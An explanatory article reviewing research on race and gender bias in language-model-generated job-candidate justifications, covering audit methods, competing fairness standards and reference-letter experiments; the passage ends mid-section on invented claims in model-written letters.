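# Race and Gender Bias in How Language Models Describe Job Candidates, and What Equal Quality Would Require

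## The question and the hiring research behind it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write many of the short texts about job applicants, including reference letters, résumé summaries, recommendations and a few lines on why a candidate suits the role. All of these are *justifications*, meaning generated texts that describe a candidate's suitability for a job. Researchers have been testing whether a justification changes when the candidate's apparent race or gender changes but the qualifications stay the same. They took most of their method from economists who study employers and much of their vocabulary from psychologists who study human letter writers.

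An invented example shows the kind of difference researchers look for. A logistics manager's résumé lists seven years of experience, a team of twelve, an 18 percent cut in late deliveries and a new training scheme for junior staff. A recruiter pastes it into a chatbot and asks for two sentences on why the candidate would make a good operations manager. When the name on the résumé is Matthew Baker, the chatbot answers: "Matthew led a team of twelve and cut late deliveries by 18 percent. He is a decisive manager who gets results." When only the name is changed, to Sarah Baker, it answers: "Sarah is a warm and dependable manager of a team of twelve. She built a training scheme for junior staff and cares about their progress."

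Sarah's text leaves out the delivery figure, and Matthew's leaves out the training scheme. Neither is hostile, but someone who reads both might judge the two differently as candidates to run the department. But the difference may be random, since the chatbot might have produced both texts for Matthew if the recruiter had asked twice.

### How such texts enter hiring

Both applicants and employers use language models to describe candidates. HireVue, which sells hiring software, reports in its *2026 AI in Hiring Report* (2026) that candidates use AI to write résumés and cover letters. Referees can use the same tools, and *Can AI Mitigate Bias in Writing Letters of Recommendation?* discussed that use in medicine as early as 2023. On the employer's side, a system may condense each résumé into a few sentences, which a recruiter reads first or another model scores. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem,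 Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) studied this use of summaries.

Most figures on AI use in hiring come from companies with something to sell. Resume Genius' *AI Impact on Hiring 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,500 US hiring managers and hiring team members, reported that 87% of hiring managers use AI somewhere in recruitment, which includes everything from screening to scheduling interviews. CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* covers a survey with narrower, more relevant figures. In that survey, 21% reported using AI in interviews to write questions, take notes or summarise information about candidates, and 35% used it to screen or rank applications.

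### Preference, description and quality

Three questions about Matthew and Sarah are easy to confuse. The first is which of them the model scores higher, gives a higher salary or chooses when asked. The second is how it describes each of them. The third is whether Sarah's description is as good as Matthew's.

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) had models read real applications for teaching posts, summarise each candidate's qualifications in prose, and then rate the candidate from 1 to 5. They asked for the summary because writing one first tends to improve the rating, but their main analysis used only the overall hiring rating. The study therefore gives evidence about which candidates the models prefer, and the summaries could have differed in many ways without affecting its result.

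Bias can also differ between outputs about the same candidate, so checking only one can miss it. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) collected a salary estimate, a ranked list of jobs and a short rationale for male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. The salary estimates were 1 to 3 percent higher on average for the male versions. The job lists leaned only slightly towards management for men, while the rationales used more words of warmth for women.

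It is harder to judge whether two different descriptions are equally good, because that depends on which of several competing standards for good justifications is used. Research on human employers mostly covered the other two questions, and treated them separately.

### The correspondence experiment

Preference is hard to study from ordinary employment data. If employers hire fewer Black applicants with apparently similar records, they may have seen something in the applications that the researchers did not. Economists therefore sent pairs of actors, one Black and one White, to interview for the same jobs. But two actors always differ in more than race, and knowing the study's purpose may affect how they behave.

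A *correspondence experiment* replaces the actors with written applications from fictitious people. Researchers assign the names at random and count the replies. Because the same résumé goes out under different names, a difference in average reply rates can come only from the names.

In the best-known example, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements for sales, clerical, administrative and customer-service jobs in Boston and Chicago between July 2001 and May 2002. They sent most employers four résumés, two stronger and two weaker, with one distinctively White name and one distinctively Black name in each pair. They took the names from Massachusetts birth certificates and used a street survey in Chicago to check that people read them as intended. Of the 2,435 résumés with White names, 9.65%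 received a callback, compared with 6.45% of the 2,435 with Black names. That is a gap of 3.2 percentage points, or about 50% more callbacks for White names. Stronger résumés raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for White names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names.

The count by advertisement matters just as much for anyone applying the method to a chatbot. About 88% of employers treated the two groups alike, nearly always by calling nobody. Of the rest, 111 favoured the White applicants and 46 favoured the Black applicants. The bias appears when these two totals are compared. A researcher who had looked at a single employer would most likely have seen no difference, and could easily have seen one in the opposite direction.

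Two decades later, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) ran a much larger version of the experiment in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sending more than 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 Fortune 500 companies. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points, about 9% of the contact rate for Black applicants. This proportional gap is much smaller than the earlier one because these employers answered far more applications (24% within 30 days). Kline and colleagues suggest that very large employers may also be less biased than those in earlier studies.

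There was no significant average gender gap, but the gap varied widely between firms, with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. Some firms favoured men and others favoured women, so the average concealed unequal treatment in both directions. An average can also conceal unequal treatment by a language model if its output changes with the candidate's name but doesn't consistently favour any group.

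Neither callback experiment shows how employers would have described the applicants, because an employer who does not call leaves no text to study.

### Why researchers counted words in letters

The evidence on descriptions comes from reference letters. Trix and Psenka (2003), in *Exploring the color of glass*, read 312 letters for people whom a large American medical school had hired between 1992 and 1995. Letters for women averaged 227 words, compared with 253 for men, and the letters' typical phrases presented women as teachers and men as researchers. Trix and Psenka also drew on LaCroix's earlier observation that some college recommendations strung together words such as polite, quiet, gentle and friendly. On this view, these words are a problem, though none is negative, because they take the place of comments on the student's academic work.

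Psychologists already sorted such words by distinguishing *agency*, the pursuit of one's own goals, from *communion*, the pursuit of relationships with others. *Towards gender-inclusive job postings* traces this distinction to the psychologist David Bakan. Agentic language presents a person as leading, initiating or achieving, and communal language as warm, helpful or cooperative. Matthew's justification is agentic and Sarah's is mostly communal, but building a training scheme is also an achievement, so the sorting can be rough.

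Madera, Hebl and Martin (2009), in *Gender and Letters of Recommendation for Academia*, measured the distinction by counting words, to be more objective than researchers' own readings. They used a program to calculate what share of the words in 624 letters for 194 applicants to a psychology department appeared on each of two lists. The communal list included "kind", "helpful" and "tactful", and the agentic list included "assertive", "confident" and "ambitious". Letters for women contained more communal adjectives and fewer agentic ones, even after the researchers allowed for publications, honours and teaching experience. A broader index of words about thinking, action and achievement showed no such difference.

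People associate leadership and high-status work with agency, so a letter that praises only a candidate's warmth may help that candidate less. In a second study, Madera and colleagues found that communal wording went with lower ratings of hireability.

Communal adjectives made up only 0.69% of the average letter and agentic ones 0.81%, or roughly two words of each kind in a 250-word text. One adjective more or less therefore changes a single letter's score a great deal, and only large collections give a stable average. The pattern also does not appear in every study. *Linguistic Analysis of Racial and Gender Biases in Letters of Recommendation*, a 2026 study of 431 letters for neurology residency applicants, found no significant gender difference in its main comparison. The case for applying the same word lists to race is more indirect, because the lists came from research on gender. *Gender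 and culture bias in letters of recommendation* (2023) argues that racial inequality gives rise to similar perceptions because it also involves one group holding more power.

A deeper problem, which Madera and colleagues acknowledged, is that each letter was about a different person. The women in the sample may really have been more communal at work, or the referees may have seen no difference and merely felt more comfortable mentioning a woman's kindness. The researchers could not tell which from their data.

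### Matched pairs and repeated runs

Language models let researchers run the correspondence experiment on wording. A professor can't write about the same student under a second name without remembering the first letter, but a model can, and it can produce a thousand such letters in an afternoon.

Researchers change an *identity cue*, which is a name, pronoun, honorific or membership that suggests race or gender. A *matched pair* consists of two prompts that differ only in that cue, and their outputs. In the example that opens the paper by Keita and colleagues, one candidate applies both as Mrs. Emily Walker, an "understanding" professional, and as Mr. Ryan Allen, a "technical" one. Because the adjectives also differ, a model that praises Emily's understanding may just be repeating what it read. The researchers tested for this and found that the differences in warmth and agency largely followed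 the adjectives they had inserted, while the name, honorific and pronouns alone rarely had a significant effect on these measures. Their résumés are realistic, since real applicants do describe themselves in such terms, but where wording is concerned, they are not strictly matched pairs.

Even a strict pair needs something to compare it with. Chatbots usually choose each next word partly at random, so the same prompt sent twice tends to give two different texts. This is *run-to-run variation*, and a name has an effect only in so far as changing it alters the text more than a repeat would. Nghiem and colleagues built the comparison into their design. They measured how far two summaries share a vocabulary with the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words found in both texts divided by the number found in either. Then they took the difference

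Δ = J(across names) − J(within the same name)

where the first term is the average similarity of summaries under different names, and the second the average similarity of two runs under the same name. Suppose two runs for Matthew share 80% of their words, and a run for Matthew and one for Sarah share 78%. Then Δ is −0.02, and the name accounts for 2 points of the difference where a naive comparison would have blamed it for 22. In the actual study Δ was negative for all four models tested, though small. The prompts had told the models to refer to every candidate neutrally, as "they", since otherwise "he" and "she" would have registered as differences by themselves.

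### What else a name signals

Random assignment shows that the name caused the difference, but not which of the name's associations did. *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity* (Crabtree, Kim and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 4,026 people in the United States about 600 full names. Respondents thought people with Hispanic names were about 20 percentage points less likely to be citizens than people with White names, and they guessed that people with Hispanic or Black names had lower incomes and less education.

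Class is particularly hard to separate from race. *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (Gaddis, 2017) reports that in New York birth records, about 92% of children named DaQuan and about 92% of those named Jabari had Black mothers. But only 13% of the mothers who chose DaQuan had attended college, compared with 57% of those who chose Jabari. Gaddis also found that people are less likely to recognise a name as Black when more educated Black mothers favour it. Researchers who pick the names that signal race most clearly will therefore tend to pick names that also signal a poorer background.

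Names can also suggest age. Johfre (2020), in *What Age Is in a Name?*, found that respondents imagined people with the Black names in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study as younger than people with the White names. None of the 228 names she tested suggested someone both old and Black.

It is unclear how much this matters for the classic result. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked whether names from less educated families drew fewer callbacks and found no sign that they did. Among their Black female names, Latonya had the least educated mothers and a callback rate of 9.1%, while Aisha had the most educated mothers and a rate of 2.2%. But each female name appeared on about 200 résumés, so chance could explain much of that difference. The safest remedy is to use many names for each group, so that no single name's associations can determine the result. Nghiem and colleagues used 40 first names for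 each combination of race and gender.

All these surveys record what people associate with a name, and a model may associate something else, so some researchers ask the model directly. Gaebler and colleagues found that their models usually named the intended race and gender more than 90% of the time. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify race from full profiles that also listed memberships. The models almost always recognised the Black, Hispanic, Asian and Arab versions, but they identified the White versions as White in only 8% of answers and mostly replied that they could not tell. For those models, comparing a Black candidate with a White one was closer to comparing a Black candidate with one whose race was not specified.

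## What equal quality could mean for two written justifications

Suppose a model writes two justifications from the logistics manager's résumé. Text A is for Sarah: "Sarah has seven years of experience in logistics. She leads a team of twelve and has cut late deliveries by 18 percent." Text B, for Matthew, makes the same three claims and adds a fourth: "He is a born leader." The résumé supports the three shared claims, including that the candidate leads a team, but nothing in it shows an inborn talent for leadership.

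Text A is more accurate, but a recruiter with forty summaries to read may prefer Text B because it draws a conclusion that Text A leaves to the reader. Anyone who calls the texts equal or unequal is relying on some standard, usually without naming it. There are at least five such standards, and they lead to different judgments even in this small example.

### Invariance and score parity

The simplest standard is *invariance*: a justification should not change when only the identity cue changes. Bouchard (2024), in *Bring Your Own Prompts*, treats résumé summaries as a plain case for it, because names and pronouns should make no difference to what a summary contains. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens*, write the requirement as

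E[t(M(x′), M(x″))] ≤ ε

where x′ and x″ are the two prompts of a matched pair, M(x) is the model's output for a prompt, and t measures how different two outputs are. E is the average over many such pairs, and ε is the largest average difference that the tester will accept. The attraction is that nobody has to decide what a good justification looks like, so a tester can check thousands of résumés without asking an expert. Text B contains a sentence that Text A lacks, so the pair fails unless ε is generous enough to let it through.

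Run-to-run variation spoils this version of the standard. Suppose the model adds "born leader" to 30% of its texts, whatever the name. If a tester draws one text for Sarah and one for Matthew at random, the chance that exactly one of them contains the phrase is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. So 42% of pairs differ although the name has no effect at all. Xu and colleagues therefore compare two whole sets of outputs:

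E[T(M(X|G′), M(X|G″))] ≤ ε

Here G′ and G″ are the two groups, M(X|G) is the set of outputs for prompts on topic X that carry one group's names, and T measures the difference between two sets. If T is the difference in how often the phrase appears, it is zero here, because the phrase appears in 30% of the texts for each group. If the phrase appeared in 45% of the texts for men and 15% of those for women, T would be 30 percentage points. The paper's own method, FiSCo, applies the same idea to all the claims in each text.

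*Score parity* is less strict. It allows individual texts to differ as long as the two groups have the same average on some chosen measure B, such as length or the share of agentic words:

|B(M(X|G′)) − B(M(X|G″))| ≤ ε

The psychologists who counted adjectives in reference letters were testing for score parity, which remains the natural way to detect a slight bias across many candidates. But the result depends on the measure. Text A and Text B are equal on words of warmth, since neither has any, but Text B is longer and has more words about leadership. Averages can also hide differences. A model could write detailed texts for women who apply to personnel departments and thin ones for women who apply to run warehouses, and do the reverse for men. Men and women would then have the same average, even though a woman applying to run a warehouse would get a thinner text than a man applying for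 the same job.

### Why ε has no principled value

All three formulas end in ε, and nobody has a principled value for it. Xu and colleagues note little consensus on how to set it. Bouchard offers a toolkit of measures but leaves the thresholds to each user, because they depend on regulation, the setting and what the people affected care about.

The distance between two texts is a poor guide to harm. Changing "cut late deliveries" to "helped cut late deliveries" adds only one word but takes the credit away from Sarah. If the same three facts appear in a different order with different verbs, the texts differ greatly word by word, but nobody is harmed. The normal amount of variation also depends on the task. In Bouchard's experiments, one model's paired outputs had an average similarity of 0.90 when it summarised conversations, and 0.51 when it completed open-ended prompts such as "The woman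 should work as". Some of that gap may be bias, but some must come from the freedom that an open-ended prompt allows. A threshold of 0.7 would pass the first task and fail the second, however much of the gap was bias.

Setting ε to zero doesn't help either. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) opens with an invented case of two equally qualified people whom a hiring system rejects. The system tells one that his application doesn't clearly show leadership across departments, and that the firm should reconsider him once he has filled the gap. It tells the other only that she "does not appear to meet the current requirements". To test whether real models do this, Veldanda collected 400 pairs of explanations from five models, covering hiring, medicine, credit and law. The study compared the explanations' length, sentiment, hedging and complexity, and how much they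 changed when the decision was reversed. The median difference in length was 13.5 words. Differences were statistically significant on all eight measures, with p-values below 10⁻⁶².

Those p-values are much weaker evidence of bias than they appear. Veldanda took the absolute size of each difference and tested whether it was typically above zero. An absolute difference can't be negative, so with 400 pairs the test produces a p-value of about this size whenever nearly every pair differs even slightly. The models ran on their least random setting, which reduces variation between runs, but the test didn't compare names from the same group. Swapping one White man's name for another might have changed the explanations just as much. The signed differences, which Veldanda analysed separately, are better evidence of bias because differences in opposite directions can cancel out.

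Xu and colleagues drop ε and use a significance test on the two sets. This is sounder because it compares differences between groups with differences within them, but it shows only whether a difference is detectable. That depends partly on the number of runs, so a trivial difference becomes significant with enough of them and a serious one is missed with too few.

To justify a value of ε, researchers would have to measure how much a change in wording alters a candidate's chance of an interview, decide how large a change in that chance is tolerable, and choose an ε that keeps the effect of wording differences within that limit. US employment law has a rule of thumb for comparing selection rates, but it doesn't cover how candidates are described.

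### Support, reader effect and stability

*Support by the record* is the share of a justification's claims that the candidate's record backs up. Text A scores 3/3, or 100%, and Text B scores 3/4, or 75%. This is the first measure by which one text is better than the other and not just different. It also allows quite different texts for two candidates with different records, and it protects the employer as well as the applicant.

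This measure takes a lot of work to apply, because someone has to check each claim. Veldanda left out factual correctness for this reason, as it would have required correct answers or expert judgement for every case. Checkers also have to use some discretion. A lenient one might accept "born leader" as a loose summary of running a team of twelve, and then both texts would score 100%. More seriously, the measure doesn't account for omissions. "Sarah works in logistics and has a team" is fully supported but wouldn't help her at all. A second measure could count how many of the résumé's main achievements appear in the text, though someone would have to decide which ones those are.

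The *reader effect*, or how much a justification raises or lowers a reader's willingness to hire, matters most to the candidate. Suppose 60 out of 100 recruiters would interview the candidate after reading Text A and 66 would after reading Text B. By this standard, Text B is better by six points because of its one unsupported claim. The standard is most useful for separating differences that matter from differences of style. If "dependable" and "decisive" persuade equally well, it doesn't matter which word a candidate gets.

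The drawback of equal reader effect is that it accommodates readers' prejudices. Suppose recruiters are less ready to believe that a woman is a born leader, so that Text B persuades only 62 of them when it carries Sarah's name. The same words now help Matthew more than Sarah, and a model could equalise the effect only by writing something stronger for her. When readers are biased, equal reader effect and invariance are therefore incompatible, and whoever builds the system has to choose between them.

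*Equal stability* means that justifications for different groups should vary equally little between runs and in response to irrelevant details. This matters because an employer normally reads only one text about each candidate. The manager's résumé has four main points, including the training scheme that Texts A and B both leave out. Suppose that ten texts for Matthew each mention two of these points, while five texts for Sarah mention all four and five mention none. The averages are identical, but an employer who reads one text about Sarah has an even chance of seeing none of her achievements. A perfectly stable model can still be unfair, for example if it calls Matthew a born leader in every text but never describes Sarah that way.

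### Two equally poor texts

The table shows how the standards apply to Text A and Text B. Its last column applies them to a different pair, in which the model writes "A hard worker with a good attitude" for both candidates and the résumé supports neither claim.

| Standard | Text A and Text B | The same empty sentence for both |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance | Fail, because B has an extra claim | Pass |
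| Score parity | Pass on words of warmth, fail on length | Pass |
| Support by the record | A is better, 100% against 75% | Pass, at 0% each |
| Reader effect | B is better, if readers like the phrase | Pass, if readers treat the two names alike |
| Stability | No verdict without repeated runs | Pass, if the model always writes this |

The empty sentence does so well because each standard compares the texts with each other and sets no minimum. Veldanda acknowledges this problem in the *Explanation Fairness* measure of how much an explanation changes when the model has to justify the opposite decision. Explanations can count as equal whether they are well grounded for everybody or vague for everybody.

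One way to avoid the problem is to include quality in the definition of fairness, as Vérine, Pinot and Le Bronnec (2026) do in *Equalized Generative Treatment*. The usual fairness criteria for generative models concern only how often a model produces each group. A model that invents biographies passes if half of them are about women, even if it writes those badly. Vérine and colleagues prove that a model can match the right proportions exactly and still reproduce one group much less faithfully than the others. In their simplest illustration, the distance between the model's output and the real data is 0.02 for one group and 1.98 for the other. They propose that this distance should be about equal for every group. They show that this requirement ties a model's overall quality to the group that is hardest for it to reproduce, so it makes sense to train the model by repeatedly improving its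 output for whichever group it currently reproduces worst.

That idea is attractive for justifications because it discourages a developer from achieving equality by making Matthew's text worse. But it requires measuring the distance between the model's texts and a collection of good ones. If the collection consists of real letters, a model could match it perfectly by reproducing the communal adjectives that referees gave to women. A more promising minimum for hiring is a high level of support for everyone and a check that each text includes the candidate's main achievements. Testers could then compare groups among the texts that meet this minimum.

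### How far the impossibility argument reaches

In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue that no general-purpose language model can meet the technical definitions of fairness that researchers developed for narrower systems, such as those that predict whether borrowers will repay. Only some of their four arguments apply to an employer who uses a model for the single task of justifying a hire, so it may still be worth choosing between standards for that task.

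One of them concerns unawareness. A lender can delete the gender column from its data, but a language model learns from ordinary text full of references to gender, nationality and religion, and it can predict an author's age, location and gender from Reddit posts. Removing all such information would ruin the text. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a sentence in which Alice's childhood in Portugal explains why she found a trip to South America easy, which loses its point if Portugal is removed. These problems apply to the model however it is used, but an employer can instead remove the name and pronouns from the résumé before the model reads it. Bouchard rates the risk as substantially lower when prompts contain no such terms. The protection is only partial, since mention of a women's football team or maternity leave also indicates gender.

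Another argument, which doesn't apply to hiring, concerns the people who produce the content that models use. If a chatbot explains how to roast coffee without sending anyone to the websites it learned from, there is no exposure to share fairly among those websites.

The strongest argument for the word "impossibility" is the variety of uses. Anthis and colleagues cite a mathematical result that no nontrivial model can be fair across all the populations it might be used on. They add that a correction for one task can damage another, because a lender may have to ignore a person's sex while a doctor has to know it. Restricting the model to one type of job, in one country, with one kind of document, removes most of this difficulty, but it returns if a vendor sells the same summariser to hospitals, banks and builders in ten countries.

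Part of the critique applies even to a narrow task. Some studies claim to test what a model would do if a person belonged to another group, but they only alter the prompt. Anthis and colleagues object that realistic counterfactual people would differ in more than the features visible in the text. This objection applies to matched pairs, which are also made by altering the prompt.

They also argue that two systems that are each fair on their own may not be fair in combination. This applies fully to hiring software, which often combines several systems. A summariser might satisfy score parity on length and warmth but add "born leader" mostly to men's summaries. If the next model gives points for leadership, interviews will depend on a phrase that no tester measured.

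Anthis and colleagues also cite an older result that several measures of equal error rates cannot all hold at once. That result concerns predictions that later prove right or wrong, such as whether a borrower defaults, whereas a written justification has no single right answer to check it against. They acknowledge that they did not develop their own argument mathematically and that new definitions may get around it. They recommend testing models in specific contexts, which they believe can succeed. For one hiring task, the paper's title overstates the obstacle. The two remaining problems are chains of models and the meaning of "the same candidate from another group".

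### Whether identity should ever change the text

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, gave the second problem its standard mathematical form. A system is counterfactually fair if

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every output y and every other value a′ of the protected attribute. A is the attribute, such as race, X is everything else that the system can observe about the person, U stands for background factors that nobody observes, and Ŷ is the output. The left side is the probability of an output for the person as they are. The right side is the probability for the same person, with the same background factors, in a world where the attribute had been different.

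"Counterfactual Fairness" illustrates its definition with car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to like red cars, so an insurer charges more for red cars. People of a certain race also tend to like red cars, but are no more aggressive than anyone else, so the insurer overcharges them even if it never looks at race. This pricing fails the definition because changing a driver's race would also change the likely colour of the car, and therefore the price. The insurer can fix this by estimating aggressiveness itself, which may require taking race into account.

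A tester who replaces Sarah with Matthew leaves the rest of the résumé alone, but this counterfactual would also change whatever being a woman had caused. If logistics firms tend to give women smaller teams, a male Sarah might have led twenty people. A model that accurately reports her team of twelve then satisfies invariance, and the record fully supports its description, but it fails counterfactual fairness. To pass, it would have to describe what she could have achieved under better conditions, which no résumé can confirm. The definition therefore suits a prediction of someone's potential better than a report of their record. It also sets no minimum quality. Kusner and colleagues note that it does not specify how good the system's predictions must be, and the empty sentence about a good attitude would satisfy it.

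Under a weaker version of fairness, some effects of a candidate's race or gender may legitimately influence the output. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) applies this to generated content by removing selected sources of disparity and keeping those that someone has judged permissible. Whether to permit a disparity that arises because women lead smaller teams is a moral question that the mathematics doesn't settle.

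In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019), Kohler-Hausmann, a law professor and sociologist, argues that this whole approach misunderstands race by treating it as something a researcher can switch while everything else about a person stays the same. That idea is influential, and *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) traces it through audit studies, computer scientists' fairness criteria and US law. On Kohler-Hausmann's account, slavery, segregation and immigration law made the racial categories what they are, and those categories affect what a person's other characteristics mean. In her example about sex, a man and a woman with identical résumés apply for jobs in identical skirts. They are not identical candidates, because the skirt means something different on each of them. Whether it is discriminatory to turn the man away depends on what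 employers may fairly expect people to wear, which no experiment can settle.

Kohler-Hausmann thinks audit studies are good evidence of discrimination because most people already agree that applicants with the credentials in these studies deserve the same treatment, not because the researchers have isolated race.

The predominant view among causal researchers, as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe it, defines the effect of race as the effect of perceived race. This seems to fit a language model even better than an employer, since the model's only information about the candidate is the prompt, which the tester fully controls. But changing an identity cue can still change what else the résumé implies. Suppose it says that Sarah was president of a society for Black engineers. Changing "Black" to "White" wouldn't create a matched version, because it would suggest something very different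 about her, and deleting the line would also remove a leadership post. Invariance is therefore a clear standard for names and pronouns, but a doubtful one for memberships. The objection matters less for names than it first appears to, because the experiment still measures the name's effect, and few people would dispute the moral premise that the same résumé should get the same description whatever name is on it.

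Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue more directly that models should sometimes treat groups differently. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) for language models and found that 32 rewarded treating every group alike. They then wrote eight of their own, with 2,000 questions each. For half of the questions, the correct answer distinguishes between groups. One question asks what a clothing shop that bans headwear may forbid a job applicant to wear. It may forbid a baseball cap but not a hijab, because US law requires employers to accommodate religious practice. Four of the benchmarks test facts and four test values. Wang and colleagues insist on separating the two because people can reasonably reject the values.

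They tested ten models in late 2024. The two that looked almost perfectly fair on older benchmarks rarely scored above 0.75 on the new ones. Telling models to be unbiased usually made them worse at recognising real differences. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would reply that neither sex was once it was told to be fair.

Wang and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and warn that their results may not apply to tasks such as writing a recommendation letter. The results give no reason to write different texts for Sarah and Matthew from the same résumé. They matter for the remedy, because a model instructed to ignore identity might also leave out the presidency of the Black engineers' society, which is a real achievement.

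More recent models differ widely in how they handle the distinction between prediction and decision. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) presented six models with 697 pairs of equally qualified people and asked both who was likely to do better and who should. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 treated the two people equally far more often when deciding than when predicting, while GPT-5.5 showed little difference or the reverse. The paper took equal treatment as the right decision, but it acknowledges that supporters of affirmative action might favour the disadvantaged candidate when qualifications are equal. That dispute is easier to avoid in written justifications, because a model can give both candidates full credit even when only one can get the job.

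### Arbitrary differences that favour no group

Some differences have nothing to do with identity. When Bhargava and colleagues forced the models to choose between identical candidates, all six favoured whichever one the prompt listed first. A model might likewise write better justifications for people called Matthew than for people called Mark, without changing the average quality for men, women or any race. On Kohler-Hausmann's account, this would not be racial discrimination, because the difference between the two names has no history comparable to that of race, though it may still seem unfair to people called Mark.

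One argument in the philosophy of automated decisions is that an arbitrary decision does not, by itself, wrong the applicant. A decision is arbitrary in this sense if it fails to serve the decision-maker's own aims, as when an employer interviews only people with purple shoelaces. That employer is foolish, but applicants have no right to an employer that pursues its own interests efficiently. The principle of treating like cases alike adds nothing, because two applicants are alike only relative to some purpose, so the complaint is again that the employer is serving its purpose badly. An employer that announces its criteria and then ignores them may still wrong people who relied on the announcement. Rejecting someone for their race is wrong even when it serves the employer's aims, which suggests that the wrong does not come from arbitrariness.

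The argument changes when one system replaces thousands of separate decision-makers. An applicant rejected by one eccentric manager can try elsewhere, but if most employers in an industry use the same system, or different systems built from the same data, the same person may be rejected everywhere. Shutting someone out of a large part of working life is a serious harm that requires a justification. An arbitrary rule has no justification, and even a rule that serves employers well may not have a good enough one. Because the wrong is the repeated exclusion, it can occur even when no racial or gender group does worse on average. Its seriousness depends on how many employers share the system and how much the opportunity matters. One remedy is to add some randomness so that the same people are not rejected every time.

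For written justifications, this partly reverses the case for stability. Suppose a widely used model writes a weak summary for Mark. If the weakness comes from run-to-run variation, the next employer may well get a better summary. If the model reliably writes worse texts for his name, employer after employer will get a weak one, yet the model would score perfectly on a test of stability.

The comparison with purple shoelaces also has a limit, because a justification makes claims about a particular person, while an employer who chooses by shoelaces has said nothing false about anyone. If a justification understates the size of the team Mark led or leaves out his best result, he can object that it misrepresents him, even if only one employer ever reads it.

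## Experiments with reference letters and biographies

Reference letters are a convenient test for language models because research on human-written letters provides a prediction and word lists for checking it. Most experiments test for score parity on measures such as the share of agentic words or sentences. The best-known results come from 2023 and 2024 models that developers have since replaced, and only a few researchers have run similar tests on newer ones.

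### Kelly and Joseph

Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to write reference letters in two tests. In the smaller test, each prompt gave only a name, gender, age and occupation, such as Kelly, a 20-year-old female student. Two names, five ages and twelve occupations made 120 letters. With so little information, the model had to make up nearly everything. In one letter, the referee claims to have worked with Joseph for over 15 years.

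Wan and colleagues compared the wording with an odds ratio. For any list of words,

OR = (a₁ / b₁) / (a₂ / b₂)

where a₁ is the number of times that words on the list appear in the men's letters, b₁ is the number of other words counted there, and a₂ and b₂ are the same figures for the women's letters. Suppose agentic words appear 59 times per 10,000 other words for Joseph and 50 times for Kelly. The ratio is then 1.18, which is what the study found for its agentic list. It was 0.91 for communal words, 0.84 for words about family and home, and 1.00 for professional words. These are modest differences with no significance tests attached, and because each gender had only one name, they may reflect something about Kelly and Joseph in particular.

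The larger test is closer to how people use chatbots. Wan and colleagues took two paragraphs from each of a set of Wikipedia biographies, mostly of creative workers such as actors, comedians, writers and chefs. They made male and female versions by swapping pronouns and inserting random names, then asked for a reference letter based on each version. ChatGPT wrote 6,028 letters, half for each gender. Alpaca, a small open model that often failed at the task, produced 4,228 usable ones.

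The swap was rough because it left the careers unchanged. One letter recommends "Kiril Renner" but lists the films and César awards of a well-known French actress. Another credits a man called "Christoph Walters" with a female role in *The Color Purple*. The model may have linked some of these careers to the real people, or been given facts that fit only one gender.

A classifier then labelled each sentence as agentic or communal, and each letter's score was its percentage of agentic sentences. To compare the two groups, Wan and colleagues used the t-statistic

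t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where m is the average score for a group, s is the standard deviation of its scores and n is its number of letters. They did the same for positive and formal sentences. ChatGPT's letters for men were more agentic (t = 10.47) and more positive (5.93), and chance could hardly explain either result. They were also slightly more formal (1.48), but with a p-value of 0.07 this misses the usual 5% threshold. Wan and colleagues counted it as significant because they set theirs at 10%. For Alpaca, the agency figure was 8.42.

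The t-statistic grows with the number of letters, so a large value doesn't necessarily mean a large difference. With 3,014 letters for each gender, a t of 10.47 corresponds to a difference of about 0.27 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random letter for a man would be more agentic than a random letter for a woman about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if gender made no difference. That difference is enough to matter across thousands of applicants, but a reader couldn't detect it by comparing two letters.

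The vocabulary also doesn't divide by gender as neatly as the paper's title suggests. "Warm", "emotional" and "stunning" were among the ten adjectives most typical of ChatGPT's letters for women, but "kind", "generous" and "humble" were among the ten for men. Alpaca's ten for women included "impeccable", "illustrious" and "remarkable". The paper's most striking contrasts, such as a woman who is "great to work with" and a man who is "a true original", come from passages the researchers selected by hand.

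### Sentences that the model invented

The models added claims that were not in the biographies they were given. To find these claims, Wan and colleagues used a natural language inference model, which classifies whether one text follows from another. They compared each sentence of a letter with the whole biography and treated it as invented if it did not follow. Then they tested whether the invented sentences were less agentic than the full letters for women, and more agentic than the full letters for men.

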